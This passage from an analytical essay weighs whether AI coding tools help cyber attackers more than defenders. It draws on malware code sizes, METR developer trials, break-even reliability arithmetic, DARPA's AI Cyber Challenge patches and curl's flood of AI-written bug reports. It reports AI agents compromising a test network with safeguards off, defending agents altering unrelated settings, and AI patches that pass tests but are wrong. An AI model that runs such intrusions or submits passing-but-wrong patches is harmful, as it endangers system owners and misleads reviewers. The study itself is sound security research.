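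| Program | What it is | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Dexter (2012) | Malware for shop payment terminals | 2,701 |
| Snort | Intrusion detection system | 46,526 |
| Zeus (2007) | Malware for stealing bank logins | 61,752 |
| Bash | Command-line program for Unix systems | 160,890 |
| SpyNet (2014) | Malware for controlling computers remotely | 179,682 |
| ClamAV | Antivirus program | 714,085 |
| gcc | Compiler | 6,378,290 |

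Until the mid-1990s, malware rarely exceeded 1,000 lines of code. From 2007 on, many samples had tens of thousands. Calleja and colleagues describe this as growth of nearly tenfold per decade, but the rate they fitted, 11% a year, amounts to a little less than threefold per decade. The largest samples had grown larger than the security product Snort but were still much smaller than ClamAV or gcc.

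Newer data do not continue the trend. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,032 Windows malware programs, dated up to February 2025, from the code-sharing site GitHub. The programs averaged 5,721 lines, slightly fewer than the 6,567 in the older collection. Li and colleagues think modern malware stays small because ready-made packages supply more of its functions, malware writers increasingly use compact scripting languages, and some malware logic now runs on cloud servers. Python was the most common language, with 1,765 programs. The projects in METR's first trial were about 190 times as large on average.

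These counts support the hypothesis, but both collections contain only code that someone released or leaked. Of the 456 older samples, 318 were viruses, a largely historical type. The code on GitHub may include demonstrations and hobby projects that no criminal ever used. Tools from intelligence services are probably rare in both collections. The line counts also omit the packages a program calls and the server software behind it, which the attacker still has to choose, connect and keep running.

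Some of the lines of malware code took no effort to write because they were reused. Calleja and colleagues found hundreds of blocks of code that different malware programs shared, including one of about 22,000 lines.

A job can also be much smaller than the program it involves. A developer who maintains a million lines of code may need to understand only a few hundred of them to fix a bug. Defenders write small new programs too, such as the hospital team's script for checking its machines. And successful malware becomes an old program that needs maintenance, so Conti employed testers much as an ordinary software company does.

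Combining the early trials with Amdahl's law shows how large the effect would be if the hypothesis were right. The table keeps the invented coding shares of 0.6 for the lone attacker and 0.3 for the vendor, but replaces the threefold speed-up assumed for both with measured changes in time.

| Worker and code | Change in coding time | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker, small new program (Peng and colleagues) | −55.8% | 1.50 |
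| Vendor, if the same saving applied | −55.8% | 1.20 |
| Vendor, large old project (Becker and colleagues) | +19% | 0.95 |

If AI helped both sides equally, the attacker would pull ahead by a quarter, only because coding takes up more of the attacker's time. Once the vendor's help depends on its codebase, the attacker pulls ahead by more than half. This is the most favorable case for the hypothesis, since it pairs the easiest exercise with the hardest setting and ignores that the two trials tested different tools.

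### Attackers have to read large codebases too

The hypothesis concerns code that attackers write, but attackers looking for vulnerabilities also have to read the defender's code, which may run to millions of lines. They usually lack design documents, unpublished tests, and colleagues who remember why a check is missing, and they often lack the source code too. If coding assistants work poorly on large codebases, they should work poorly for attackers as well.

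This is a strong objection to any claim based only on the size of malware. It is a weaker argument that AI helps both sides equally, because METR's trial suggests that AI helps more when people don't know the code. AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large gains for people working in unfamiliar codebases. An assistant that finds the right file might save a newcomer a day, but it does little for an expert who already knows which file to open.

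In a hypothetical case, a maintainer needs 4 hours to trace a crash to its cause and an outsider needs 40. An assistant that answers questions about the code might cut the maintainer's time to 3 hours and the outsider's to 10. The outsider would then work 4 times as fast as before, and the maintainer 1.33 times as fast. The defender would still have an advantage from knowing the code, but a smaller one.

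Attackers can also skip much of the work that makes large projects hard for AI. In a separate test, Becker and colleagues found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested change to the projects in the trial, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke formatting rules. A maintainer has to fix these problems before the change can be merged. An exploit only has to work against one target, so its author doesn't need to meet a project's standards.

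But many defenders are outsiders too. Project Zero's researchers read unfamiliar code, and so does a developer who inherits a system after its author has left. A government office with an old COBOL program that nobody there understands may gain as much as an intruder from an assistant that explains the code, if the assistant knows COBOL well enough. The maintainers who gain least are those who know their code best, and they are probably more common at well-staffed open-source projects and large software companies than at the organizations that struggle most with security.

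### What newer agents changed

The other reply to the hypothesis is that tools have improved most at what it says they do badly. Coding agents no longer need the whole codebase in view, because they search the repository and open the files that look relevant. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reports that in an early test on 2,294 real problems from GitHub projects, the best model solved about 2%. By 2026, the model behind Project Glasswing's rise in disclosures could search large products for vulnerabilities. That model was not on general sale, but general agents have improved in the same way.

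METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see what had changed, and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. As in the first trial, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

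| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Replacing the 19% increase in time with the returning developers' 18% saving raises the vendor's speed-up on the whole job from 0.95 to 1.06. But both intervals from the second trial include zero change, so the figures alone do not establish that AI helped.

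METR thinks these results understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the study. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

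These effects mean the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, and METR calls its data very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. The same effects also make the two groups hard to compare. The hypothesis predicts that the new developers, who have more small and young projects among them, should gain more than the returning ones, but they gained less. The intervals are wide and an unknown number of tasks is missing from each group, so the difference could easily be chance and isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

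Studies that observe developers instead of assigning them tasks avoid the problem of refusals but have others. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. Engineers who adopted the agents in the first week merged about 24% more pull requests (interval 14.5% to 33.7%) than they would have without them, according to a statistical model based on colleagues who never used either agent. The effect did not fade measurably over the four months, whereas an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that gains disappeared by the third month.

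All these engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% comes on top of any gain from that tool. A separate analysis compared each engineer's own weeks and found 50% more merged pull requests in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks with none. The heavier weeks may have contained easier work, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this result only as an association. They also note that their employer sells such tools. Still, Microsoft maintains some of the largest and oldest codebases in the world, so a lasting gain there is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are of little use on established software. Mid-career engineers gained less than the most junior engineers and senior managers, which is consistent with the idea that people with the most day-to-day knowledge of the code benefit least.

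*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study, measures how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. It combines public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers, and matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Commits, the small batches of changes that programmers record as they work, rose by 40% with autocomplete. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. With all three, the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

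Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that follows the coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They model each stage as a combination of two inputs, the output of the stage before (X) and human effort (H), that cannot easily replace each other. Their estimate of how easily one replaces the other, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, and both start at 1, the output of a stage is

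Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises X to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises only to about 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output could not rise above 1.26. This ceiling comes from people having to handle more output, whereas the similar ceiling in Amdahl's law comes from the share of time that coding used to take.

The difference between commits and releases matters more for comparing attackers and defenders than codebase size does. A vendor's fix protects users only once it is released, so the 30% gain in releases is the better guide to the vendor's gain. An attacker's script is useful as soon as it runs on the attacker's own machine, so the figure for commits is more relevant, although an attacker with many more scripts still needs targets to use them on. Demirer and colleagues did not study attackers, and their sample of public projects leaves out most of the internal software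 that companies have to defend.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 project at a large Brazilian bank that used AI agents to extend established systems so that people without an account could sign documents digitally. The bank had planned six three-week rounds of work for a team of four. One engineer with four AI agents delivered the project in three rounds and accepted 90% of the generated code without structural changes. An agent that could read all nine of the project's repositories drafted the specifications, and other agents wrote code and tests from them.

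A single project with no comparison group, described partly by the engineer who did it, cannot show a typical gain. Much of the code was also new, despite the brownfield label, because part of the first round went into creating new repositories. The new code had to connect to old systems, and those connections caused most of the rework because nobody had documented how other programs should interact with those systems. The engineer had worked at the bank for four years and could often fill the gaps from memory. An intruder would lack that knowledge, but would need to understand only the one connection that gave useful access.

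## How much error each side can tolerate

Coding assistants make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on who uses the code. An attacker who runs a faulty script against a thousand strangers' servers can try another script, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may have to cancel appointments. If attackers can use unreliable code and defenders can't, an assistant that is right only most of the time helps attackers more, even if it speeds up both sides' coding equally.

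### When unchecked output is worth using

Let p be the chance that a piece of output is right. Using it brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and producing it costs c either way. The average result of using it unchecked is

pG − (1 − p)L − c

This is above zero when

p > (L + c) ÷ (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, the lowest chance of being right at which the output is still worth using. Suppose, using invented figures, that G = 100 and c = 1 for both sides. An attacker who loses 1 when a script fails breaks even at 2 ÷ 101, or about 2%. A defender who loses 400 when a patch breaks a working system breaks even at 401 ÷ 500, or about 80%.

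The table uses the same figures to show the average result per use as an assistant improves. A negative number means the user is better off without the output.

| Chance of being right | Attacker (L = 1) | Defender (L = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | −251 |
| 60% | 59 | −101 |
| 80% | 79 | −1 |
| 90% | 89 | 49 |
| 99% | 98 | 94 |

At 60%, the assistant is useful only to the attacker. Going from 90% to 99% adds about a tenth to the attacker's result but nearly doubles the defender's. For anyone already using the output, each extra percentage point is worth (G + L) ÷ 100, which is about 1 for the attacker and 5 for the defender. Defenders lose more from a failure, so they have no use for weak tools, but they gain more than attackers from improvements once the tools are good enough to use.

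The gain also depends on what would happen without the output. A flaw that nobody is attacking can wait a week for a careful fix. But when criminals are already exploiting a flaw, a patch that works today might be worth 1,600 to the same defender, and the break-even reliability falls to 401 ÷ 2,000, or about 20%.

METR's estimates of time horizons show roughly how much the required reliability matters in practice. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it should complete with a given probability. In March 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for a 50% chance of success, but only a little over 1 hour for 80%. A user who could accept failure half the time could therefore give the model tasks about ten times as long as a user who needed 80% success. The size of this gap depends on how METR fits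 its curve. When it counted the model's occasional failures on very short tasks as successes, the estimates became 9 hours and just over 2 hours, a ratio of about four.

Newer models have longer horizons, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along very similar trends. If that continues, users who need 80% success will get the same abilities as users who need 50%, but two or three doublings later. A software vendor may want something closer to 99%, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

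### Cheap failures and repeated attempts

Guo and colleagues forecast that AI will initially favor attackers, largely because errors hurt defenders more. Attackers can rerun or adjust a failed attack, while any kind of mistake hurts defenders. A detection system that raises a false alarm can block normal work, and one that misses an intrusion leaves the intruder inside. Someone also has to verify an automatically written patch before deploying it, so AI doesn't fully automate patching.

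Guo and colleagues add that attackers mainly want scale and defenders mainly want reliability. An attack that fails on one system may work on another, and large campaigns can target millions of machines at once. Defenders find it hard to rely on a model if they can't tell why it flagged a program or predict when it will be wrong.

Lohn makes a similar point about keeping systems running. Users tolerate only so many restarts, and contracts may limit how long a network can be down, so defenders can't install every fix as soon as it is ready. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers, grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other industries. Teams of experts already produce such updates, so Lohn suspects that AI would have to outperform human experts to make them much more reliable.

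Attackers may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, 100 attempts give an 87% chance that at least one works, so a tool that fails 98% of the time can be very useful to them.

But attempts are often not independent. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, five attempts raise the share of tasks solved from 50% to about 66%, because retries don't help with the tasks the agent always fails. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success on any task, would raise it to 97%.

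The same applies to attacks that already run at scale. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that attempts by worms (self-spreading malware) and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because every copy tries the same technique. He considers what would happen if AI made each attempt different.

### Attacks that take several steps

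An attacker needs only one successful campaign, but that campaign may require many steps to work. An intruder might have to communicate through a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and copy data out without looking suspicious. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 35% of the time. At 70% per step, it works about 3% of the time, and at 50%, 0.1%. Code that works half the time is good enough for many single jobs, but a chain of ten such steps will almost always fail unless the attacker can retry the ones that don't work.

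Lohn's model combines these chains with repeated attempts. Suppose a target has n layers of defense, an attacker gets past each one with probability q, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᴺ

With q = 0.5 and five layers, attackers need 22 attempts for an even chance of getting in. With ten layers, they need about 710. Each added layer roughly doubles the number of attempts required, so five more layers can offset about a 32-fold increase in attacks.

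Attackers who learn from their failures do much better. In another version of the model, a layer that an attacker has broken stays broken until the defender notices. An attacker then fails only ten times on average while getting through ten layers with q = 0.5, and the defender has to notice one of those failures. In Lohn's example, a target has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5% of attempts. If 100,000 attackers try, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is under 5%. Raising detection to 10% of attempts cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million.

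Few organizations have 15 separate defenses that are all this hard to break. The Heartbleed flaw let attackers take other users' private information from web servers with few other defenses to get past. Equifax's attackers got in through a single forgotten application. The model shows why layers and detection are valuable, but it doesn't estimate how many real targets have them.

Long chains of attack steps also protect defenders less as agents become more reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated network with stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in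 all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12.

This is strong evidence that a capable agent can complete a long attack, but much weaker evidence about the risk of detection. No security team was watching the network, so a failed step only delayed the model. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

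### What a failed attack can cost

Attackers can lose a great deal when they fail against a defended target. Lohn notes that failed attempts may reveal their intentions, techniques or infrastructure. Defenders share what they discover, often through automatic updates to antivirus software, so one failure can make a technique less useful against many other targets. Mistakes can also expose the people behind an attack.

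Suppose an intelligence service has one zero-day exploit for a closely watched network. If the attempt fails, the service may lose the exploit and alert the target. With a gain of 100, a cost of 1 and an invented loss of 150, its break-even reliability is 151 ÷ 250, or about 60%. While the service is still developing the exploit on its own copy of the software, it loses almost nothing when a test fails. It can therefore tolerate far more errors during development than in the attack itself.

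How much error attackers can tolerate also depends on their goals. If they want to remain in a network for a year, they may have to break in again each time defenders remove them. If they need stolen information before a crisis ends, defenders only have to delay them. Even ordinary criminals work to avoid some failures. Conti's testers repeatedly checked its malware against antivirus products, presumably because the group earned nothing from malware that a victim's computer blocked.

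Mistakes do little harm in much of the code that defenders write. A security analyst might ask an assistant for a query that searches login records. If the query fails with an error message, the analyst loses a minute. As an invented example, suppose a working query gains the analyst 10 units, a failed one loses 2, and trying it takes 1 unit of effort either way. The query is then worth trying if it has more than a 25% chance of working. Mistakes also do little harm in test scripts that run on a copy of a system and in many small internal tools.

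But the loss is small only if the analyst can see the mistake. A query that silently skips one server might hide an intruder, and a script that omits one machine from a list could give the same false assurance as Equifax's incomplete patching. Backups and manual ways of working, which Lohn notes limit the damage from attacks, can also limit the damage from bad code. If a technician can restore a server from backup in ten minutes, the loss in the earlier patching example might fall from 400 to 20, which would lower the break-even reliability from 80% to 17.5%.

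### Agents attacking and defending the same machines

*Cybersecurity AI*, the contest study that found AI attackers and defenders nearly even, shows how much the comparison depends on what counts as a successful defense. Its 23 matches took place on Hack The Box, an online platform for practicing hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical, vulnerable Linux machines. Each team ran two agents on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. One attacked the opposing team's machine, knowing only its network address, and the other defended the team's own machine with full administrator access. Teams scored points for capturing files from their opponent's machine and for keeping their own services available.

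The table counts results for the 46 team runs, two from each match. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference from the attackers' success rate at least this large if the true rates were equal.

| Result | Team runs | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defending agent patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
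| Patched, with services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Patched, with services fully available and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers when they only had to patch, but slightly less often than attackers when they also had to keep services running. Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched a vulnerability lost some availability, and *Cybersecurity AI* reports that the defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability. In 8 of the 11 matches that had a winner, neither team captured a file, and uptime alone decided the result. Damaging errors like these make defenders reluctant to use unchecked output.

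The attackers had trouble with long chains of steps. Of the 13 agents that got in, 6 captured the file showing they had an ordinary user's access, and only 1 went on to take full control. The paper suggests that 15 minutes was too short for many multi-step attacks.

*Cybersecurity AI* treats the results under the stricter definitions as near-parity, but 46 runs are too few to establish that. When defenders had to patch and keep services available, the data were compatible with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders, in percentage points. The strictest definition also counts a defender who patched nothing as a failure, even if nobody got in. Attackers entered only 13 machines, so the other 33 (72%) had no intrusion. By that measure the defenders did very well, although often because the attackers performed poorly.

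Defense is easier in a contest like this than in a company. The agent had complete control of one machine and needed nobody's approval to change it. It didn't have to test a long chain of other software or wait long before a fix could go live. A team could lose at most 200 points for downtime, a mild penalty compared with grounded flights.

In other ways the contest was harder for attackers than real life, where intruders may have months to work and can choose an easier target. But attackers in the contest didn't face the main risks of a clumsy attempt, which are using up a rare exploit and being arrested. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results do not measure fully independent work. The study used only Linux machines and one model, which is much weaker than those that solved Zero Energy. The company that led the study makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper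 urges defenders to adopt that software.

### Which tasks tolerate mistakes

Tolerance for error varies within each side's work. The ratings below are rough judgments about output that nobody checks before using it.

| Side | Task | Likely cost of a mistake | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Trying a known flaw on thousands of unrelated targets | Some missed victims | High |
| Attacker | Developing an exploit on a private copy of the software | Another attempt | High |
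| Attacker | Using a zero-day on a closely watched network | A lost exploit and an alerted target | Low |
| Attacker | Staying hidden in a network for months | Discovery and removal | Low |
| Defender | Writing tests that run on a copy of the system | Another attempt | High |
| Defender | Searching logs for signs of an intruder | A minute if the mistake is obvious, a missed intrusion if not | Varies |
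| Defender | Patching a system that people depend on | An outage, or a hole that stays open | Low |
| Defender | Automatically disconnecting or wiping suspicious computers | Lost work and interrupted services | Low |

A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can do much of the job with tasks that tolerate errors, but a state trying to get into one particular, well-guarded network can't. Defenders can use unreliable help for a lot of preparation, but mistakes do more damage once a fix reaches a working system. Weak assistants therefore probably help opportunistic criminals most, especially against small organizations with few layers of defense and nobody watching for failed attempts.

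More reliable assistants would also help both sides with tasks that tolerate little error. Defenders would gain most from help with patching live systems, which holds them back now, and state attackers from help with long intrusions into guarded networks, where a single mistake can expose the operation.

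## What it costs to check AI-written code

Defenders can check an assistant's output before deciding whether to install it. If the check works, a bad patch wastes some of their time instead of causing an outage, so an assistant that is wrong half the time can still be useful. How useful it is depends on how much work the check takes.

### Adding the check to the formula

In the break-even formula, p is the chance that a piece of output is right, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of producing it. Suppose that checking each piece costs v and catches every error. The user now pays c and v every time, gains G when the output is right, and loses nothing more when it is wrong. The average result is

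pG − c − v

and using the assistant pays when

p > (c + v) ÷ G

The loss L no longer matters. With the earlier invented figures of G = 100 and c = 1, and a check that costs 20, the defender breaks even at 21 ÷ 100, or 21%. Without a check, and with a loss of 400 on each bad patch, the same defender needed about 80%.

The table gives the defender's average result per patch at several prices for the check.

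| Chance of being right | No check | v = 5 | v = 20 | v = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −251 | 24 | 9 | −31 |
| 60% | −101 | 54 | 39 | −1 |
| 80% | −1 | 74 | 59 | 19 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 69 | 29 |
| 99% | 94 | 93 | 78 | 38 |

Cheaper checking can help a defender more than a much more reliable assistant. With an assistant that is 60% reliable, cutting the cost of the check from 60 to 5 adds 55 to the defender's result. Raising the assistant's reliability from 60% to 99% while the check still costs 60 adds 39.

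A check is worthwhile only while its cost, v, is below (1 − p)L, the average loss it prevents. For this defender, a check that costs 20 is worthwhile until the assistant is right 95% of the time. An opportunistic attacker who loses 1 when a script fails should never spend more than 1 on a check, so this attacker's threshold stays at about 2%. Checking greatly narrows the gap between the two sides but doesn't close it.

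Real checks also miss errors. If a check misses a share m of them, the threshold becomes

p > (c + v + mL) ÷ (G + mL)

With the same figures, the defender's threshold rises from 21% to about 44% if the check misses one error in ten, and to about 74% if it misses half. A check that takes more work may therefore be better if it misses far fewer errors.

The formula also assumes that one person bears both c and v. When a stranger sends a patch or a bug report to a software project, the stranger bears c and the project's maintainers bear v. The stranger has a reason to send it whenever the likely reward exceeds c, however much work it makes for the maintainers.

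### Why an exploit is easier to check than a patch

To show that an exploit works, an attacker needs one input that makes a program do something it shouldn't. A single run shows whether the exploit works, so an agent can keep revising and retrying without a person's help. A patch, however, must stop every input from triggering the flaw and keep every legitimate use working as before. Each test covers only one case, so even a thousand passed tests leave other cases unchecked.

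Suppose a program reserves 255 bytes of memory for a file name and crashes on anything longer. An assistant writes a patch that rejects names of more than 255 characters. A test with a 300-letter name passes, but an accented letter can take two bytes, so a name with 200 of them still crashes the program. A second patch cuts long names short, which stops the crash but makes files with similar names overwrite each other. A third is correct but duplicates a check that exists elsewhere in the project, so maintainers must keep both copies up to date. All three patches would pass a test that repeats the original crash.

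Attackers' checks have limits too, because an exploit that works in one setup may fail in others. One example comes from curl, a free program and code library for moving data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg has led its development for thirty years. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from late 2026, he describes a serious flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. The researcher who found the flaw supplied a complete working demonstration. Outside that prepared setting, success depends on how the program's memory is arranged, which varies with the Linux distribution, the versions of supporting libraries and the application that uses curl. Stenberg expects that most attempted attacks would only cause a crash.

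An exploit that works on the attacker's own copy may therefore fail on the target. Attackers can reduce that risk for open-source software by building copies of common set-ups. They can't easily copy a bank's in-house program or a rare industrial controller, so the live system is the only place to test, and a failed test may alert its owner.

A successful run also shows only that the attacker got in. Whether anyone noticed depends on many conditions, as does whether a patch breaks anything. Conti employed testers for this reason. A criminal who doesn't mind being discovered can skip that expense, but an intelligence service usually can't.

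Human approval is another check that restrains only one side. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that requiring a person to approve an agent's actions helps well-meaning users avoid accidents but does nothing to stop malicious users, who approve the attack.

### Patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in 2025, tested how well AI systems can write patches for real software. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities, and could not step in once the systems were running. The organizers had planted 70 flaws in the test code, 54 million lines of C and Java from open-source projects. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted.

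| | Planted flaws | Real, previously unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 of 70 (77%) | 18 |
| Patched | 43 of 70 (61%) | 11 |

These totals combine all seven teams, although the *International AI Safety Report* credits the 77% to a single system. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. CyberScoop reports that the teams patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, three of the Java patches came without an input that triggered the flaw, so the simplest check, running that input again, was not possible.

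The contest also shows that a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one patching system, calls a patch plausible if it stops the known crash and passes the project's functional tests. The organizers wanted correct patches, so they inspected the submissions by hand after the contest. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), which uses the challenge's Java flaws, describes a test script that shows a system whether its patch passes but gives no other guidance on what the code should do.

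*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that the team's system submitted 48 patches for 43 flaws and produced plausible patches for 42 of them. After inspection, the organizers gave points for 31, so about a quarter of the flaws that the system seemed to have fixed earned no points.

In the invented example, a defender who installed such patches with no further check would be right 74% of the time but lose about 32 per patch on average. Paying 20 for an inspection that catches every error would turn that average loss into an average gain of about 53. DARPA's $359,000 total covers computing and the use of AI models but not the inspectors' time, which a company using these patches would have to pay for.

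Forty-two patches from one team are a small sample, and the models that wrote them are now more than a year old. Newer models write better patches, but that alone doesn't reduce the work of inspection, because an inspector who expects nine good patches in ten still has to read all ten to find the bad one.

### What maintainers accept

METR, which ran the trials of developers' speed, has studied whether code that passes automatic tests also satisfies a project's maintainers. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with automatic tests for each solution. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

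The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They would have merged only 68% of these, so METR scored the AI's changes relative to that rate. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI's changes that passed the tests. On average, the share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. The tests rarely failed a useful change, since maintainers would have accepted a failed solution for only 1 of the 27 problems METR checked.

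METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem. An organization under attack could temporarily accept a badly written patch, but not one that leaves the flaw open or stops another service. The overall rejection rate therefore overstates the problem for emergency patches but describes routine maintenance fairly well.

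Each model had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which made the study harder for AI than ordinary work, but METR also made it easier by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the human versions of the changes averaged only 17 lines. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and expects better instructions to solve many of the problems.

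The way the maintainers treated human work shows that a careful check can also reject good output. If a check rejects a share r of good patches and they are wasted, the threshold becomes (c + v) ÷ ((1 − r)G). With r at 32%, the defender's threshold rises from 21% to 31%. In practice, though, a rejected change usually needs only a small repair, and the maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptance on average.

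Agents do much better in ordinary projects by a simpler measure. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged 84% of agent-written pull requests. This is consistent with METR's result, because developers choose which agent-written changes to submit, can correct them beforehand, and can revise them during review. The 84% therefore measures the combined work of people and agents, after people have done some of the checking.

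Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards. That work fell mostly on experienced core developers, who are often the people a project relies on to assess security reports. Evidence on later maintenance is more favorable. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an experiment with 151 professional developers in which AI cut the median time for a task by 30.7%. Other developers then extended that code without AI, and took about as long as those who extended code written by people alone.

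### Cheap reports and costly checks at curl

Stenberg has written about curl's security reports for years, so readers can trace how AI changed their quality and the work of checking them. curl has about 176,000 lines of C code and, in 2025, had a security team of seven, most of whom had other jobs. From April 2019, the project paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, about $500 for a minor one and nearly $5,000 for a serious one.

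By late 2024, curl's bug bounty program had received 477 reports. Stenberg recounts in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and an earlier post that 15.4% of them described real vulnerabilities, 19.4% described ordinary bugs, and the rest described no real problem. He could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes, but he already worried about long, convincing reports that were false, because those took much longer to disprove.

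AI made such reports common. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (July 2025) estimated that AI "slop" made up about 20% of submissions and that only about 5% of all that year's reports had been genuine. Each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If every report took that long, the team would have spent 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability, compared with about 10 to 80 hours at the old rate of 15.4%.

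Senders needed only a few minutes with a chatbot, so a 5% chance of $500, worth $25 on average, was a decent return. Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive. He noted that code contributions caused curl much less trouble than security reports did, because about 200 automatic checks run on every proposed change and nobody has to look at it until it passes. curl had no such filter for security reports.

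The false reports nearly disappeared in the spring, though probably not because of the money alone. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the share of reports describing genuine vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, while reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost every sender now used AI, and most reports were very good. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend in his informal poll.

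| Source of claims | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty program, 2019 to 2024 | 477 | 15.4% |
| Reports in the first half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Reports in spring 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |
| Scan with Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

Better reports brought more work for the curl team. Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl used to get in two months. The team has to check each claim and, if the flaw is real, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, and publish a notice. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, described spending almost all his days this way, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. In July the team refused new reports for a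 month to recover.

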